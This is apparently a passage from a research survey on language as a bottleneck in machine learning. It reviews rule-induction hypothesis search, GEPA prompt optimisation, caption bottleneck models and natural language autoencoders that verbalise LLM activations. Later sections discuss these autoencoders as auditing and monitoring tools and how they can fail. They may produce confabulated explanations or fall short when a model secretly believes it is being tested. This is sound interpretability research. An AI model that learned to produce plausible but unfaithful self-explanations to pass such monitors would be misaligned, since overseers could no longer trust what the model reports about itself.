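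*Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 100 tasks in which a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another. For each set of examples, GPT-4o writes 64 possible rules in English, condenses them to eight and turns each into Python programs. The system runs the programs on the examples and revises them if they fail. Mean accuracy was 48.7%, compared with 35.9% when GPT-4o wrote a program directly and 52.1% for people.

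As in the 2018 paper, this comparison mixes the effect of language with the effect of search. The direct method makes one attempt, while the hypothesis search calls the model up to 257 times. Some evidence suggests that the English rules matter. When both the original list and the condensed list contained a correct rule, the system solved the test example 95.9% of the time, against 37.0% when neither did. But differences in task difficulty would produce the same pattern, since both the rule and the program are easier to get right on easier tasks.

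The main bottleneck was proposing the rule. At least one of the 64 hypotheses was correct in only 46.4% of trials, and condensing the hypotheses lost about a quarter of those successes. Parab and colleagues also found that 45.4% of the programs that passed the single test example did not match the true rule, as judged by a language model. L3's experiments also tested each learned concept on just one new input, so its accuracy may overstate how often it found the right concept.

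In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025), Berman stopped using Python as well. ARC-AGI consists of puzzles in which a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a hidden transformation. The language model Grok 4 writes 30 sets of English instructions, and other copies of the model apply them to the example grids. If no set gets every example right, the system revises and combines the best ones, for up to 40 attempts in all. The procedure is very close to L3's, but uses one general model instead of two specialised networks.

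Berman switched from Python to English because the transformations in the second version of the benchmark were too intricate to code neatly. The system scored 29.4% on that version, a record at the time. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists a later public record of 72.9% for an ensemble of models that writes programs, so English has not replaced code on these puzzles.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) point to GEPA as a way to apply similar loops outside puzzles, provided that something can score the results. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which Klein of the original L3 paper co-wrote, introduced the method. It improves the prompts of a system built on language models without changing the models' weights. A language model reads records of what the system did, including error messages, and rewrites a prompt to address the failures. If the new prompt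 scores better on a small batch of tasks, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger validation set.

L3 used scores only to choose among finished descriptions, whereas GEPA also uses written feedback to decide what to try next. GEPA can revise any prompt that does best on at least one validation problem, unless another prompt makes it redundant. On four benchmarks this gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when Agrawal and colleagues always revised the top-scoring prompt.

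Across six benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score by 9.6 points, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights, raised it by 3.7. GEPA used about 3,900 trial runs on average, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics, with 38% against 32%. Prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a different company's model, by 9 points, which a change to Qwen's weights could not have done.

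These gains depend heavily on the task. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tried GEPA on two newer reasoning models. On mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4% for one model and from 85.2% to 90.8% for the other, although the second gain came mainly from making answers complete and readable. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require facts from several documents, it helped neither model. Agrawal and colleagues had reported a 20-point gain on HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B, but their system had to search for the documents, while Giummarra and colleagues supplied the paragraphs, so a better prompt could improve more in the earlier test.

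Giummarra and colleagues also estimated how much a search can appear to gain by luck. If $k$ candidates are all equally good, the best of them will still seem better than the starting point by roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation problems and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score differences between candidate and starting point. With 20 candidates, 50 problems and the $\sigma$ they measured, this comes to about 8 points. In that run SkillOpt, a similar method that edits a page of instructions, gained 6 points in validation but only 0.4 on new problems. In string editing, L3 chose among 100 descriptions with just five examples, so it had even less data to choose with, although exact outputs made each example a strict test.

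## Does a readable description show what the model is doing?

Andreas, Klein and Levine claim that L3 makes learned models easier to understand as well as more accurate. In the introduction, they write that the inferred descriptions often agree with human ones when correct, and help with debugging when incorrect. In the section on images, they write that the descriptions "rarely match the ground truth", although accuracy is high. These statements could both be true, because people wrote the descriptions for string editing and treasure hunting, while a grammar generated the image captions. But the only evidence for interpretability is a set of example outputs. The main text doesn't report how often the inferred descriptions agree with human ones in any domain, or test whether people understand a model better after reading its description.

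Researchers could test the claim by showing people a description and asking them to predict the model's output. In two of the four string-editing examples shown earlier, "regulation" and "initials", a reader who followed L3's description would predict a different word from the one L3 wrote. Four examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a clear description can mislead readers about the model's output. The later human studies by Srivastava and colleagues tested whether people could use an agent's rules, not whether the rules described the agent accurately.

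A description is readable if a person can understand it, sufficient if it gives the next part of the system enough information to do its job, and faithful if it accurately describes what the model represents or does. L3's descriptions are readable, but that alone doesn't make them faithful.

### What L3's bottleneck guarantees

In the image and string-editing tasks, all of L3's information about a new task passes through the description. The weights stay fixed, so L3 treats two tasks identically if they lead to the same description. The description also can't hold many accidental details. Twelve words from a 30-word vocabulary can carry at most 59 bits, while the 512 numbers that *Multitask* fits take up 16,384 bits at the usual 32-bit precision.

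The bottleneck doesn't guarantee that the interpretation model interprets words as a person would. If each English word in the training descriptions were replaced with a different nonsense word, such as "blick" for "red", L3 would perform just as well, because its networks learn what words mean only from those descriptions, but nobody could read the results. L3's descriptions are readable because its training descriptions were, not because of the bottleneck. Even with ordinary English, the interpretation model might ignore "cyan" or treat "above" as "near", and the description would look the same. The search could make this worse, because it picks whichever string gives the lowest loss, even if the interpretation model misinterprets it.

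In the treasure-hunting task, even the guarantee about information no longer holds once fine-tuning changes the agent's weights. The agent could learn to dig two cells to the right of the triangle while its instruction is still to dig one cell to the right.

### Sentences as the parameters of a statistical model

Zhong and colleagues give the sentences to a general-purpose language model already trained on English, which reduces the risk that the model will interpret them differently from a human reader. Their method summarises datasets by clustering texts, tracking how topics change over time, or explaining how classes differ.

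Each sentence is a predicate $\phi$, such as "is sports-related". The language model checks whether it is true of a text $x$ and returns $[\![\phi]\!](x)$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Given several predicates and a vector of weights $w$, the probability of a text is

$$p(x \mid \vec{\phi}, w) \propto e^{\,w^{\top} [\![\vec{\phi}]\!](x)}$$

Suppose "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3. An English recipe scores −5 and a Spanish football report scores 3, so the football report is $e^{8}$ (about 3,000) times as probable as the recipe.

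Zhong and colleagues fit the predicates and weights in three steps:

1. Replace each predicate with a vector $\tilde{\phi}$, and replace its yes-or-no answers with the dot product $\tilde{\phi} \cdot e_x$, where $e_x$ is a numerical representation of the text. Fit the vectors and the weights by turns.
2. Sort a sample of texts by their dot products and ask a language model what the high-scoring texts have in common. Keep the five proposed predicates whose answers best match the scores.
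3. Remove the least useful predicate, fit a new vector in its place, and put that vector into words. Keep the candidate that fits the data best, and repeat this step ten times.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on datasets with known predicates. They measured recovery with the F1 score, which is 1 when the learned and true predicates pick out exactly the same texts. The average F1 was 0.64 for both clustering and time series, and 0.73 for classification. In clustering, asking a language model for predicates directly scored only 0.27, and the method without the vectors scored 0.56.

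The wording was harder to recover. GPT-4 rated each learned predicate 1 if it meant the same as the true one, 0.5 if it was related and 0 if it was irrelevant, and the average for clustering was 0.57. These examples come from a set of encyclopedia articles:

| True topic | Learned topic | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| athlete | sports | 0.98 |
| politics | a political figure | 0.96 |
| building | historical buildings | 0.92 |
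| artist | music | 0.37 |

"Athlete" and "sports" mean different things but match almost the same articles in this dataset, so the fit is weak evidence for which description is right.

### Classifying images from captions alone

A readable layer can also carry information that its labels don't describe. Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts from an image, such as "red wing", and then predict the class from those concepts. If the two stages train together and the first passes exact probabilities to the second, those probabilities can encode extra information, which researchers call information leakage. For example, 0.71 might mean a red wing on a beach and 0.74 a red wing in a forest, while a person reading either number would see only that the wing is probably red.

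In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) try to prevent leakage by training the stages separately. A vision-language model with fixed weights writes several captions for each image, usually five. A program replaces class names and broader category names with neutral terms such as "the object", so that the captions don't name the class. A separate text classifier then learns to predict the class from the captions. It never receives the image, and its errors never change the captioner, so the two models can't develop a private code. This bottleneck is stricter than L3's, because L3's interpretation model still receives the new image.

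The caption system classified 200 bird species with 76.9% accuracy and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with 73.9%. HybridCBM, a leading concept model that works from images, scored 84.3% and 83.7%. The caption system was 15 points behind on flowers and one point ahead on food. The two systems use different underlying models, so the gaps are only a rough guide to how much the captions leave out.

Cagliyan and colleagues also tested whether editing the captions changes the predictions. For the 20 classes with the most errors in each of three datasets, they added a phrase that the classifier associates with the correct class, and accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points. Because they chose the phrases for their effect on the classifier, the gain shows that it responds to them, but not that it understands them as a person would. Separate training also allows other shortcuts. If the captioner habitually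 uses certain wording for one species, the classifier could rely on that habit instead of on the features described.

### Turning activations into text and back

Caption bottleneck models are new systems built to be readable, and they can't explain an existing one. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are meant to explain existing language models. They come from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Like L3, NLAs use a text bottleneck, but they grew out of work on interpreting language models. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, and Slava Chalnev independently built one at about the same time as Anthropic.

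An NLA describes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. It consists of two models adapted from the one under study. The verbalizer (AV) receives an activation $h$ in the place where a word's numerical representation would normally go, and writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor (AR) reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

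$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\big], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to closer reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\big]}$$

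Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the NLA would explain 0.70 of the variance.

The loss doesn't require the explanation to be readable or true. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the reconstructions usually explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60 to 80%. A penalty during further training keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its warm-start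 style. In early experiments without a warm start, some explanations became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

The finished NLAs don't seem to rely on a hidden code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

#### An audit of unexpected Russian

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

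The NLA's explanations suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in its original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which gave them evidence independent of the NLA.

#### False claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that NLA explanations often contain false claims and that readers should be skeptical of individual claims. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighboring words were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text but had no such check for claims about the model's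 reasoning.

### Does a good reconstruction mean a true explanation?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests whether an explanation is sufficient, not whether it is faithful. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an explanation that links an activation to words like "sorry" and also includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The link to those words may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing and the score would hardly change.

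They compare this with an earlier experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the representation had played no part in the answer, the experiment could have shown that. A reconstruction score can't show this because it doesn't test what the model would do if the activation were different.

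Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some experiments of this kind. Opus 4.6 had planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit", so they changed the rabbit-related words in the NLA's explanation to mouse-related ones. They used the reconstructor to turn this edit into a change in the model's activations, and the rhyme changed about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show a causal link and want them to become routine for claims about what an activation does. They also point out that independent checks are hardest to find where auditors most need them, such as when a model may secretly believe it is being tested.

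Šekrst and Geld's complaint is partly about publicity. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". They worry that policymakers will take the explanations as testimony, though they acknowledge that the technical paper is more careful.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well a reconstructor separates true claims from false ones. The reconstructor matched each activation to its own explanation in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activations. But when the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it matched the activation to the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 pairs, that is about one and a half standard errors above chance. The test covered a single natural language autoencoder and assumed that the original explanations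 were true. Since these explanations often contain errors, both versions of the claim may have been false in some pairs.

#### Training an NLA to begin with falsehoods

A more direct test is to change the summaries used in the warm start. One experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trained one NLA on ordinary summaries and another on summaries that Claude had made deliberately false. Claude then judged how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text that the model had read:

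| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reached almost the same reconstruction score, even though one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. One likely reason for the similar scores is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even in its false summaries. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, still explained 0.67 of the variance. Full training also made the ordinary NLA less truthful.

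Training removed text that didn't help reconstruction. When every summary in the warm start ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. It was the same every time, so it took up space without helping to identify the activation. But a false claim that varies with the text can help with that, so training doesn't discourage it.

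These results may not carry over fully to larger models. In the NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details were plausible. But it explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either Qwen NLA, which is further evidence that variance explained is a poor guide to whether the claims are true.

### Making the explanations more truthful

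In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that ordinary NLA training makes explanations more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also adds unsupported details. The reward depends on how closely the reconstructor can rebuild one activation from the explanation, so two explanations that fit different ranges of activations can earn the same reward. Chen's Flow-NLA instead models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. On three families of open models, it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

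Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs help with auditing. Mossing works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original NLA paper. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, a book's period, or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. So the explanations can bring out information the model has but doesn't reliably report. In another test, the NLA explanations sometimes revealed that the model had made up a fact, and they wrongly suggested this in only about 1% of honest transcripts.

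Bazzani and Mossing then gave the verbalizer activations from more layers of the model and from earlier words. They also added 50 rounds of factuality training at the end, in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. Together these changes improved most of their measures, and the factuality training substantially increased the share of true claims about the text. But the verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations. When they used factuality training from the start, false claims also fell, but mainly because the explanations became vague. For example, the verbalizer wrote that one announcement concerned an "academic event or presentation".

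With the ordinary reconstruction reward, every measure improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem and less useful for dating a book. This supports Šekrst and Geld's point that a better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

Factuality training also does not answer their main objection. Opus 4.8 checks claims against the text and likely continuations of it, and is instructed not to reward or penalize claims about the model's "inner state". One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests does concern the model's behavior. They test whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer by removing the hint and asking again. Neither their changes to the NLA nor training beyond the first 100 rounds improved the results on that test.
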